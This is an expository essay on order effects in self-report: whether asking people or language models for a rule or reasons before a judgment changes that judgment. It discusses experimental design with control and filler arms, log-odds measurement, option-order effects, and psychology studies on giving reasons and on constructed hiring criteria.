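# Order effects in self-report: does stating a rule or reason before answering change the judgments of people and language models?

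## The question and the comparisons that can answer it

Researchers ask people to give reasons for a judgment to learn how they reached it, and now ask the same of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can ask either before or after the judgment. An order effect in self-report is a difference that this timing makes to the judgment, the stated reasons or both. The subject belongs partly to survey research, where researchers have long worried about how one question affects the next, and partly to psychology, where people have argued since the 1970s about how far to trust reports on one's own thinking.

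Suppose a manager has to rate a job applicant from 1 to 10, and the personnel office also asks her what makes a good employee. If the office asks before she opens the file, she may write that reliability comes first. She then notices an eight-month gap between jobs, which she would otherwise have passed over, and gives a 5 instead of a 7. The question has changed the rating it was meant to explain. If the office asks after she rates the applicant, the 7 stands, but she may have given it because the applicant grew up in her home town. Needing an answer, she finds warm references in the file and writes that a good employee is someone colleagues like to work with. If the references had been lukewarm and the degree excellent, she might have written about education.

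Her rating is the judgment. Her description of good employees is a rule report, meaning a statement of the rule, criteria, reasons or weights that she says govern the judgment.

### Reactivity and veridicality

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, distinguish the two faults in the spoken reports of people who think aloud while solving problems. They call a report reactive if producing it changes the process it reports on, and nonveridical if it misrepresents that process by omitting thoughts that occurred or including thoughts that did not. The same definitions apply to rule reports, except that a rule report can also name the right considerations and get their weights wrong.

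Either fault can occur without the other. The manager who wrote "reliability" and then marked the applicant down for the gap gave a reactive but accurate report. Reliability did drive her rating, because she had just committed herself to it on paper. The manager who was asked an unexpected question after rating the applicant gave a false account of her rating but did not change it.

If making a report changes how a person rates, the report can match her ratings and still be a poor guide to how she rates when nobody asks for one. This problem is easy to underrate because checking the report against those ratings won't reveal it. Russo and colleagues put reactivity first largely for this reason. They see little point in testing whether a report is accurate if making it has already changed the process.

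Even when a judgment stays the same, giving a report may have changed how the person reached it, and the report may be inaccurate. Russo and colleagues cite an experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti in which thinking aloud did not change which product people chose, but led them to organize the choice more around product attributes and less around brands. People can also reach the right answer and misdescribe how they got there, so a correct answer does not show that the report was accurate.

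### Four groups of managers

To find out whether a question changed a judgment, we need judgments made without the question. Suppose the personnel office gives the same file to several hundred managers and randomly assigns them to four groups, called arms. In the rule-first arm, managers write their rule report and then rate the applicant. In the judgment-first arm, they rate the applicant and then write the report. In the judgment-only arm, they rate the applicant without being asked for a rule. In the filler arm, they do some other writing of the same length, such as restating the facts in the job advertisement, and then rate the applicant.

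| Comparison of ratings | What differs between the arms | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-first and judgment-only | The rule report, with the time and words it takes | Doing this task first changed the judgment |
| Filler and judgment-only | An unrelated task of the same length | Delay, effort or extra text changed the judgment |
| Rule-first and filler | What the managers wrote about | Stating a rule had an effect beyond that of writing something |
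| Judgment-first and judgment-only | A report still to come | Expecting to explain oneself changed the judgment |
| Rule-first and judgment-first | The order of the two questions | Order matters, but either arm may be the one that moved |

A study that runs only the two orders has only the last row to go on. Say the average rating is 6 in the rule-first arm and 7 in the judgment-first arm. It is tempting to conclude that stating a rule lowered the ratings by a point. That is correct if managers in a judgment-only arm would have averaged 7. If they would have averaged 6, stating the rule left the average where it was, and the prospect of having to explain themselves pushed the other group up. If they would have averaged 5, both requests raised the ratings. Write R, J and O for the averages in the rule-first, judgment-first and judgment-only arms. Then

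R − J = (R − O) − (J − O),

and the study has measured the left side while the question concerns the first term on the right. A result of zero is no safer, since two equal effects cancel.

This matters because a report requested after a judgment can still affect that judgment if people know the request is coming. Russo and colleagues found changes in performance even among people who worked in silence and reported their thoughts only after finishing, an effect they call anticipatory reactivity. They suggest that people who expect to report may try harder, learn from going back over each problem, or memorize a few steps to have something to report. An office can surprise a manager with the question only once, because she will expect it when she judges the second applicant.

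The average rating can also stay the same when writing a rule changes nearly every individual rating, because increases and decreases can cancel out. One manager may write "reliability" and mark the applicant down for the gap, while another writes "initiative" and marks the same applicant up for having started a business. Reactivity of this sort would show in the spread of the ratings, or in a link between the rule a manager wrote and the rating she then gave.

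The right comparison for the rule reports is between the two orders, since the other arms produce no reports. If managers who have just rated a popular applicant write about colleagues far more often than managers who have not yet rated anyone, something about the case has shaped their reports. It is harder to show that the rating itself did this. Both groups would have to read the file before the rule question, and even then a manager may well settle on a number before anyone asks for it.

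The choice of baseline is also debatable. Russo and colleagues count any change from a silent control group as reactivity, but they concede that the silent group may not best resemble life outside the laboratory. For managers who always have to justify their ratings to somebody, the judgment-only arm is the artificial condition, but only a comparison with that arm can show what the request for reasons does.

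### How a language model conditions on its context

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far, called its context, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the computation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write this probability as P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones, and point out that the earlier ones include the model's own output. So if a model rating the applicant first writes that reliability matters most, those words are input to the rating, just as the file is. If the rating comes first, it is input to the rule report. Whichever comes first can therefore influence the other without any wish to appear consistent, but experiments are needed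 to measure how strongly.

Starting each arm in a fresh context prevents a model's earlier answers from influencing its later ones. Prompting a model does not change its weights, the numbers set during training, so nothing from an earlier exchange persists unless it is put back into the text. OpenAI's guide for developers describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless" unless the developer supplies the earlier messages. The same guide describes several ways to supply them automatically, including some that carry over a model's hidden reasoning, and an experimenter could leave one of these on by mistake. With these features off, one model can judge the same case in all four arms without any arm affecting another, whereas a manager would still remember the file from the first arm.

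Because the model is stateless, the experimenter can also rule out anticipation entirely. If the experimenter asks for a rule only after the model has given its rating, the rating comes from the same context as in the judgment-only arm, and ratings in the two arms can differ only by chance. If a single prompt asks for a rating followed by a rule, the request is already in the context when the model produces the rating. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared choices followed by a brief explanation with choices alone in three models and found agreement in 96.4%, 79.4% and 98.6% of cases, although some of the disagreement may come from random sampling. It would be unwise to treat the single-prompt and two-step formats as interchangeable.

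Reasoning models complicate the judgment-only arm because they generate reasoning, often hidden from the user, before the visible answer. A reasoning model asked only for a rating may still write out criteria first, which would make its judgment-only arm partly a rule-first arm. The comparison would then measure the added effect of asking for a rule, given whatever the model would have written anyway.

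Filler needs more thought with models than with people, because extra tokens give a model extra computation before it answers. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, raised one model's accuracy on a simple task of recalling a fact and adding a number from 54% to about 72% by inserting meaningless filler such as dots. *Think Fast* (2026), however, reports no overall benefit from filler that merely counted upwards, but moderate gains for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models when the prompt repeated the question. Wang (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, replaced the numbers in models' written reasoning with placeholders. Longer reasoning then helped more than shorter reasoning, but filler of the same length gave none of that advantage.

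Restating the facts therefore gives the model a second pass over the material, so it is not neutral filler. A rule-first arm might outperform meaningless filler but not a restatement, so experimenters should run both controls if they can. However, the tasks in these three studies had right answers, so the results don't show whether filler changes a rating that has no right answer.

### Log-odds

Counting a model's answers over many runs is a coarse way to measure a small influence. If the probabilities of two possible answers are available, a researcher can compare them directly, as Jurafsky and Martin do with "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a sentence. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If a model asked whether to interview an applicant gives Yes a probability of 0.8 and No a probability of 0.2, the ratio is 4 and the log-odds is about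 1.39. The log-odds is zero when the two answers are equally likely and negative when No is more likely.

Log-odds make shifts easier to see when a model is almost certain of its answer. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, put pairs of yes-or-no questions to a small instruction-tuned model, one trained further to follow instructions after learning to predict text. Asked directly, the model gave nearly deterministic answers on 17 of 18 pairs. A shift in the probability of Yes from 0.990 to 0.998 is less than one percentage point, but it raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.2. Log-odds can also exaggerate an effect, because a shift of that size would almost never change the answer a user sees. Kang warns against treating such probabilities as if they were the spread of answers in a survey without first checking that they have any spread.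 It is best to report both the log-odds and the share of answers that changed.

### Other things that come in an order

The rule-first and judgment-first conditions differ in the order of questions. According to Pew Research Center's guidance on question order, an earlier survey question, especially the one immediately before, can provide context for the next. Two other effects with similar names can occur in the same experiment.

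The order of answer options is the order in which a single question lists its possible answers. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of asking whether unemployment or crime is the more important problem facing the country. A primacy effect is choosing an option more often when it comes early, and a recency effect is choosing it more often when it comes late. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, they analyzed 548 experiments in Gallup telephone surveys and found mostly recency effects, especially in questions that were hard to understand.

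Models vary a good deal in how much the order of options affects their answers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles and found that swapping the two gambles strongly affected conversational models but hardly affected reasoning models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), most effects of option order are small, but gpt-5-mini favoured the last-listed option by 23.3 percentage points in a yes-or-no format and the first-listed by 15.8 points in a more open one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) separately tests swapping two options and asking for several ratings together or one at a time, and finds that both can shift a model's answers.

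The order of evidence is the order in which the facts of the case appear. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) gave models two conflicting sources and swapped their positions. When both sources were text, the swap changed judgments by −11.4 to +55.6 percentage points across six model-task combinations, with no consistent direction. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), reasoning models were generally less sensitive to such reordering than general-purpose models.

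An experimenter can keep the options in one order, or alternate them equally in every arm. The position of the evidence is harder to control. When a model reads the applicant's file, writes a paragraph about good employees and then gives a rating, the paragraph separates the file from the rating, whereas in the judgment-only arm the rating follows the file directly. *Same evidence, different judgments* found that even uninformative tokens placed between two sources changed the size of the order effect, increasing it in five combinations and decreasing it in one. An experimenter can keep the distance equal by adding a filler arm, with the file in the same place and followed by the same number of tokens as in the arm where the model writes the paragraph.

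## Thinking aloud, rating confidence and giving reasons

Researchers can ask people to report on their own thinking in several ways, some of which change the judgment much more than others. Thinking aloud requires the least, because people only say whatever comes to mind during a task. Rating confidence requires more, because people have to assess their answer as well as give it. Giving reasons requires people to explain their answer, and that explanation is a rule report.

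### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, suggest why voicing a thought and explaining it might have different effects. In their model, people can readily report whatever is in short-term memory, the small store of information they are attending to. Someone adding 47 and 36 in her head who mutters "thirteen, carry the one" is only voicing words she was already using, which Ericsson and Simon call Level 1. At Level 2, a person has to find words for something she had in another form, such as a mental picture. That may slow her down, but it brings nothing new to mind.

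At Level 3, the instruction makes a person look for something to report. She may have to pick out one kind of thought, as drivers do in experiments where they report every traffic hazard they notice, or work out something she was not thinking about, such as why she made a certain move. Ericsson and Simon predict that speaking changes thinking only when the instruction calls for information the person would not otherwise have attended to. Asking for reasons is a clear case because, they argue, people may have no reasons available to report for many activities.

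For a manager reading an applicant's file, thinking aloud is therefore quite different from first writing down what makes a good employee. Thinking aloud may require no thoughts beyond the ones she was already having.

Russo and colleagues tested the prediction with 24 students and four tasks. The students solved five-letter anagrams, added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and completed Raven's matrices, puzzles about the pattern in a grid of figures. They also chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff from pairs such as a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. (The first is worth about $2.21 and the second about $2.32, so the better gamble is hard to guess.) Each student did all four tasks, each under a different reporting condition.

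On Ericsson and Simon's account, thinking aloud should not have affected the anagrams and gambles, because people already handle them in words and digits. It could have affected addition, because speaking might disturb the partial sums people have to hold in memory, and the matrices, because people would have to translate figures into words.

| Task | Expected effect on accuracy | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time, silent and aloud |
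|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | None | Up 20 percentage points | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
| Anagrams | None | No significant change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
| Addition | Possible harm | Down 14 percentage points | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | Possible change | No significant change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |

The result for gambles fits the theory poorly. Russo and colleagues speculate that people working in silence take shortcuts because multiplying probabilities by payoffs is tedious, whereas people who know that an experimenter is listening do the sums properly. If that is right, having an audience changed the answers. Each accuracy figure also comes from only six students, who did 45 problems each, and that is a small sample for a 20-point effect.

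In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people reporting their thoughts with people working in silence. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Asking people to describe or explain their thinking did change performance, usually for the better. Both kinds of request tended to slow people down. In *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of what happens when researchers ask people to monitor their own thinking, Double and Birney (2019) accept the general result but suspect that it depends on the task.

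An average effect near zero is what one would get from mixing tasks like Russo's gambles with tasks like his addition problems. Double and Birney also describe an experiment in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by the equivalent of 11 IQ points but did nothing for younger people. The same experiment found no effect on mental multiplication, which is more or less what Russo's gambles required. Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern. The average can help a researcher guess the effect in advance, but it can't replace a silent control group.

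A study with a control group can still be too small to rule out an effect of thinking aloud. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) gave 99 people trick questions, such as what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place. (The answer is second, though many people say first.) They detected no effect of thinking aloud on the number of right answers or of tempting wrong ones, but with about 50 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

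Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, argue that a claim of no reactivity needs an equivalence test, which shows whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. An ordinary significance test shows only whether the data rule out an effect of zero. Godfroid and Spino compared 28 learners of English who thought aloud while reading with 46 who read silently. Thinking aloud did not affect the learners' comprehension of the texts, but it slightly improved their recognition of made-up words planted in them.

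### Rating confidence

Now suppose the personnel office asks the manager how sure she is of her rating instead of asking for a rule. If people always have a sense of how sure they are, the question seems unlikely to change her rating. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, tested this with a judgment that requires almost no reasoning. They showed 40 students two squares of dots for 0.16 seconds, one with 45 dots and the other with 55, and asked which had more. In half of the blocks, the students clicked "left" or "right". In the other half, they chose among "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right", so they gave their answer and their confidence in one click.

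Accuracy was 78% with the plain buttons and 75% with the confidence buttons, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). The students also took about a third longer with the confidence buttons, although they were under no time pressure in either case.

A second experiment, with another 40 students, added blocks in which they clicked "left" or "right" and then rated their confidence. They were right 79.8% of the time when they gave the rating afterwards, 79.2% when they gave no rating, and 71.3% when they gave the answer and the rating together. Rating confidence afterwards had no detectable effect on accuracy or speed.

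Timing explains much of this. If a student rates her confidence after each decision, her fifth rating can't affect her fifth decision. It can affect only later ones, perhaps by making her more careful or more doubtful. The rating procedure can affect her fifth decision only through the four earlier ratings and her expectation of another. Likewise, a manager who explains each applicant's rating after giving it has already practised explaining herself by the time she reaches the second applicant.

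Such carry-over does occur. Double and Birney cite an experiment by Baranski and Petrusic in which decisions took 23–24% longer when people rated their confidence afterwards. They suggest that their own students may have avoided this effect because the students rated their confidence in only some blocks, which gave the habit less chance to build up.

Another possible explanation for the loss of accuracy is that four buttons are harder to choose among than two. In a third experiment, with 80 students, Double and Birney made half of them wait 4.5 seconds after the dots vanished before any buttons appeared. The confidence buttons lowered accuracy only among the students who did not wait. Double and Birney conclude that the harm comes from judging confidence during the decision, not from the number of buttons. This doesn't quite follow, because extra buttons might also do harm only while a decision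 is under way, and students who had waited 4.5 seconds had probably already decided. Four buttons unrelated to confidence would have been a better control, for the same reason that a rule-first arm needs a filler arm.

With harder problems, the effect of a confidence rating seems to depend on who gives it. Double and Birney describe one of their own experiments in their review. Students who rated their confidence after each of Raven's matrices solved more of them than students who did not. When the experiment was repeated with older adults, giving ratings improved the performance of people who already thought they were good at reasoning and worsened the performance of people who did not, even after controlling for actual ability. An average over both groups could easily have shown no effect.

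The word "confident" appears to be partly responsible. The same pattern appeared when people rated how confident they were that two squares had the same colour, which was unrelated to the puzzles. It was weaker when the experimenters wrote "likely" instead of "confident". Double and Birney think "confident" reminds people of their opinion of themselves. Other researchers have found no effect of confidence ratings on general-knowledge questions, so the effect may be limited to puzzles on which people expect to do well or badly.

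### Giving reasons for a preference

A request for reasons directs attention to the thing being judged. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with the ratings of food experts. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it agreed less with the experts than students who only tasted and rated the jams.

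In a second study, 243 students received information about nine psychology courses, and the researchers compared their choices with the opinions of students who had already taken the courses. One group wrote down reasons for wanting or not wanting to take each course. Another rated how each piece of information affected their interest. A control group only read the information. Both kinds of introspection led to choices further from those opinions. Giving reasons apparently had a weaker effect than rating everything, and on one measure of preference the reasons group did not differ significantly from the control group, according to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a reader's summary of the paper.

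People may also have no reason to like the jam that experts like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, where they used the students' own later feelings as the standard instead of experts. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The other wrote about their degree subject, why they had chosen it, and their career plans. This second group was in effect a filler arm, and a fairly good one, because these women also wrote down reasons, but not about the posters.

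All the women then rated the posters from 1 to 9, and at the end the experimenter let each choose one to take home. In the control group, 20 of 21 (95%) took a poster of a painting, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) in the reasons group. The ratings differed in the same direction. On average, the control group gave the Monet 7.5, the Van Gogh 6.6 and the humorous posters 3.9, while the reasons group gave them 6.6, 5.5 and 5.5.

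The wish to look consistent to the experimenter cannot explain much of this, because she threw the written reasons into a waste basket in front of the women, collected the ratings through a slot in a box, and left the room while they picked a rolled-up poster. The women might still have wanted to be consistent for their own sake.

An average of 25 days later, another experimenter telephoned and reached 40 of the 43 women. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it now, and what they would sell it for. On a combined scale, the control group's satisfaction was 0.26 standard units above the average and the reasons group's was 0.26 below. When they chose, the reasons group had rated their posters at least as highly as the control group had rated theirs.

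### How the attitude moves

Wilson and colleagues explain the results as a sequence of steps. A woman might like a Monet for reasons she would struggle to put into words. When someone asks her why, she looks for features that are easy to name and sound like reasons, and notices that some of the colours are a little dull and that a haystack is a boring subject. She then gives these features more weight, and whatever pleased her before less. Her attitude moves toward the one her reasons imply, and she chooses a poster of a cat on a rope instead. At home she stops asking herself for reasons, goes back to her usual way of looking at pictures, and is less happy with her choice.

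Wilson and colleagues agree that people often find reasons that suit the feeling they already have. The attitude changes only when the reasons that come most easily to mind happen to support a different attitude. This apparently happened in the poster study. Women who gave reasons wrote an average of 1.95 for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although women who gave no reasons did not much like these posters. For the paintings, the averages were closer, at 1.59 reasons for liking and 1.20 for disliking.

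A small calculation shows how a change of weights can reverse a choice. Suppose a woman cares about two attributes of a poster, its mood and its humour, and scores each from 0 to 10. The Monet scores 9 for mood and 2 for humour, and the cat scores 3 and 8. Write w for the weight she gives to mood, so that humour gets 1 − w. Then

liking for the Monet = 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w

liking for the cat = 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w.

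If w, the weight she gives to mood, is normally 0.7, the Monet scores 6.9 and the cat 4.5. When she has to write down reasons, w falls to 0.4 because the joke is easier to describe than the mood. The Monet then scores 4.8 and the cat 6.0, so she takes the cat home, although her opinion of how moody or funny each poster is hasn't changed.

The Monet's lead is 12w − 6, so her choice flips when w passes 0.5. If another woman's w starts at 0.9 and falls by the same 0.3, she still takes the Monet, but its lead shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.2. This is one way most of the reasons group could still have picked a painting while their ratings moved. A shift of weights also can't reverse a choice if one option is better on both attributes. Reversal is a risk when each option is better on a different attribute and the person has only a mild preference.

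Wilson and Schooler think that rating every fact about every course, as the students did, makes people distinguish less between the options. The same arithmetic fits this view, since equal weights in the poster example give the Monet and the cat 5.5 each.

The evidence for this account is limited. Wilson and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.93 between the attitude a woman's reasons implied and the ratings she then gave. But they took no ratings beforehand, and the correlation would be just as high if the women had only written down feelings they already had. The difference between the randomly assigned groups does show that the request for reasons changed something, but not that it changed the weights. Writing about the Monet may have made its colours look duller, which would lower its score on an attribute without changing the weights. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher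 would have to estimate each person's weights from many choices.

The follow-up calls also only partly fit the idea that regret comes from having switched to the wrong poster. If it did, women who gave reasons and still took a painting should have been as happy as the control group, but they averaged −0.10, against 0.23 for control women who took a painting. Women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster were the least satisfied, at −0.45, which does fit the idea, but there were only six of them at follow-up. These comparisons are too small to settle much, and they aren't randomized, because the women chose their own posters.

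Wilson and colleagues also hold that people are often unaware of why they like things. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* disputes that the experiments require this conclusion, and this seems right. A woman may know that she likes the Monet for its mood and still give mood less weight after writing about colours for ten minutes. The request for reasons changed people's choices, which is enough for reactivity whether or not people can report their weights accurately.

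The same problem matters to researchers who test products. In *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!*, Leisti, Vaahteranoksa and colleagues (2022) draw on earlier studies of image quality to warn against making people rate photographs on attributes the experimenter has picked. People may then attend less to what they would normally find important and change how much weight they give each attribute. In their own study, participants compared pairs of photographs and gave reasons in their own words. When one photograph was clearly better, people tended to settle on the most obvious difference and decide quickly. When the two were close, their attention spread over many attributes, including matters of taste such as whether the colours were pleasant. A small change in weights is also enough to reverse the choice when the photographs are close.

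### Reasons in moral dilemmas

Moral judgments seem harder to change than tastes in jam and posters. Some psychologists hold that people come up with reasons for their moral judgments only after making them. If so, asking for reasons in advance should make no difference. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) tested this in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, with three experiments on 165, 249 and 503 people.

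All participants judged whether an action was acceptable in 48 dilemmas, made from 12 stories in four versions each. For each story, a moral norm forbade the action in two versions and required it in the other two. Within each pair, the action would do more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. Researchers can therefore estimate separately how far a person's answers follow the consequences, how far they follow the norm, and how far the person leans toward doing nothing whatever the story. A single question about killing one person to save five cannot separate these, because someone who refuses may be obeying the norm or may just dislike acting.

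In all three experiments, people told to think about reasons followed norms more closely than people told to trust their gut reactions (effect sizes 0.54, 0.36 and 0.36). Thinking about reasons had no consistent effect on attention to consequences or on the preference for inaction. The two groups took about equally long once the researchers removed a few very slow participants, so extra time is not a good explanation for the difference. In the third experiment, another group took a moment to think about their gut reactions. They followed norms no more closely than the people told to trust their gut reactions, and less closely than the people told to think about reasons (d = 0.46).

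The change in people's actual answers was small. In the third experiment, people who thought about reasons accepted 4.20 of the 12 actions that a norm forbade but that would do more good than harm, compared with 4.68 among people who trusted their gut. The people who thought about reasons also accepted slightly more of the actions that a norm required but that would do more harm than good, 7.12 compared with 6.84. Because these changes run in opposite directions, counting only how often people approved of acting would have shown very little difference.

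Two features of the design limit what one can infer about rule reports. First, the people who thought about reasons also knew they would have to explain themselves at the end, and this expectation may account for some of the effect. Second, the study had no judgment-only arm; every comparison group received an instruction about gut reactions, which may itself have made people pay less attention to norms than usual.

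The ease of stating a reason does not explain the result. "Killing is wrong" is very easy to say, but so is "five lives are worth more than one", and attention to consequences rose significantly only in the second experiment. Norms must come to mind as justifications for some other reason, perhaps because people expect others to accept them more readily.

The timing of the reasons also matters. Ng and colleagues contrast their results with a series of studies by Stanley and colleagues, in which people chose an option in a dilemma and only then weighed reasons for one or both options. They rarely changed their decisions, even when the reasons supported the other option.

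### When giving reasons helps

Asking people for explanations can also improve their performance. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 69 effects from studies that prompted learners to explain material to themselves while studying or solving problems. The prompts improved learning by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.55). The explaining conditions that Fox, Ericsson and Best reviewed also improved performance on average. Ericsson and Simon regard such requests as disruptive, and explaining does change the thought process, but often for the better.

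The effect of giving reasons depends largely on whether people can put into words the things that should decide the judgment. A student who explains why each step of a proof follows may find one that doesn't, because the proof is already written in the words she needs. In other tasks, what people can say is a poor substitute for what they need to use. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which people who described a face from memory later remembered it less well, and people who tried to put their solutions to insight problems into words did worse than people who did not.

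Giving reasons seems to change people's ratings less when they know the subject. In the poster study, women who had taken few art courses rated the paintings 7.4 without giving reasons and 5.6 after giving them. Among women who had taken more courses, the ratings were 6.3 and 6.5. The difference between the two groups was only marginally significant, but Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study of political attitudes with the same pattern. They think that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs, so the first reason that comes to mind is likely to agree with the rest. Giving reasons should also have little effect on ratings of simple objects, such as can openers, because they have few features to like and people can name most of them.

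Having more time to find the right reasons may not help. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which people analysed their reasons on four occasions, and their attitudes changed about as much as after analysing them once. Attending to a feeling without trying to explain it does not seem to disrupt attitudes in the same way. This agrees with what Ng and colleagues found for people who thought about their gut reactions.

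Some writers have gone further and claimed that people make better complex decisions when they stop deliberating and let the mind work unconsciously, but *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* reports several experiments in which people decided no better after a period of distraction. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for conditions under which the supposed advantage would appear and reported further failures to replicate it. These experiments varied whether people deliberated at all, not whether they had to give reasons, so they are not direct evidence against the jam and poster studies. However, the jam and poster studies all come from Wilson and his collaborators, and each had fewer than 50 participants. Ng and colleagues' experiments are larger, and two of them were preregistered, so they are stronger evidence that thinking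 about reasons can change a judgment.

Changing a judgment can also improve it when the first reaction was bad. Wilson and colleagues give anxiety about public speaking and racial prejudice as examples where making people examine their reasons might benefit them and others. A manager who has to say what makes a good employee before she opens the file may give less weight to the applicant's home town. Her employer would probably welcome that, but a researcher who wanted to know how much the home town normally counts could no longer measure it.

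## Fixing the criteria before seeing the case

A manager rating job applicants can choose among several respectable criteria, such as good references or a good degree. If she is biased towards people from her home town and reads an applicant's file before choosing, she can favour whichever criteria suit someone from there. If she has to choose before reading the file, she doesn't know which criteria will help him, so she loses this way of acting on her bias, though she may still be biased.

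Suppose the applicant scores 9 out of 10 for references and 3 for education. She gives references a weight of w and education the remaining 1 − w, so

rating = 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w.

Because he comes from her home town, she decides that references matter most and sets w at 0.8, which gives him 7.8. For a stranger with an identical file, she thinks more about education and sets w at 0.5, which gives 6.0. She read both files correctly, and a sensible manager might use either weight. The 1.8-point gap comes entirely from changing the weight between applicants. If she commits to any single value of w beforehand, the gap disappears.

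The women in the poster study were not trying to reach any particular answer. The manager, by contrast, already leans toward one when she is asked for a rule, and asking her earlier keeps that leaning from shaping the rule.

### Criteria that suit the preferred candidate

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, use "casuistry" to mean finding acceptable criteria for a choice that really rests on something less acceptable, such as race or sex. In their six studies of hiring and college admissions, participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, compared with those of the competitors, whether they favoured their own group or another.

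According to Norton and colleagues, casuistry lets people seem unbiased to themselves as well as to others. This makes it a worse problem for self-report than lying. A manager who knowingly hides her real reason might admit it in an anonymous questionnaire, but one who believes that references matter most will give that reason there too.

People may adjust their criteria before they have chosen. Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that people's levels of prejudice predicted both which candidate they chose and how they justified the choice. Their second study showed that the justifications also arose while people were still evaluating the candidates. A manager who sees an applicant's file before stating a rule may therefore fit the rule to the applicant, even if the rule comes before the rating. To prevent this, researchers have to ask for the rule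 before they show the file.

### Choosing a police chief

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, tested both parts of this account, the shifting of criteria and the effect of fixing them. In their first experiment, people evaluated a man or a woman for the job of police chief and rated how important various qualities were for it. Some read about an applicant who was streetwise but had little formal education, and others about one with the opposite strengths. People gave more importance to the applicant's strengths when the applicant was a man, but not when the applicant was a woman. They saw no difference in toughness or communication skills between a man and a woman with the same description.

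This result alone doesn't show that the criteria caused anyone to prefer the man. People may have preferred him for some other reason and then adjusted their importance ratings to match. In that case, fixing the criteria early would not change the preference.

The third experiment, with 117 people, addressed this by changing when people rated the importance of the criteria. Some rated them before reading about the applicant, which committed them to a standard, while the others made no such commitment. Men evaluated the applicants as follows on a nine-point scale.

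| Men's ratings | Male applicant | Female applicant | Gap in favour of the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
| With commitment | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |
| Change | −0.99 | +0.78 | −1.77 |

Committing to criteria first removed the man's advantage and left the woman very slightly ahead. It lowered his rating by about as much as it raised hers, so the men seem to have been both generous to him and hard on her. The gap's disappearance is the study's best evidence that flexible criteria helped to produce the preference, because the gap should have survived the change of order if the criteria had been only an excuse made up afterwards.

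It is not strong evidence, however. If the 117 people were divided evenly by their own sex, the applicant's sex and commitment, each of the eight groups had about 15 people. The interaction, which tests whether the gap differed with and without commitment, had a p value of .04. If that value applies to the change of 1.77 points, the standard error is about 0.86 and a rough 95% interval for the change runs from 0.1 to 3.5 points, so commitment may have had almost no effect or may have reversed a large bias. A barely significant result from a small sample also tends to overestimate the effect, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance.

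The change could also have happened because spending a few minutes on what a police chief needs made people read more carefully or guard against prejudice, without committing them to any criteria. A control group that rated the importance of qualities for some other job would help separate these explanations. Without a group that only made the judgment, we also can't rule out that asking for criteria after the description widened the gap.

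### Rerunning the first experiment

Fifteen years later, in *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) tested a much larger sample. They combined materials from Uhlmann and Cohen's first experiment with materials from the pair's 2007 experiment, in which making people feel objective led them to rely more on their sexist beliefs. Uhlmann also worked on the new study, so it was not a hostile attempt to discredit the old one.

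The original pattern did not replicate. Male raters now preferred the female applicant, especially if the experimenters had made them feel objective. Female raters showed some preference for the man, but this depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Tierney and colleagues also found that the applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria people endorsed or, as before, on the traits they saw in the applicants.

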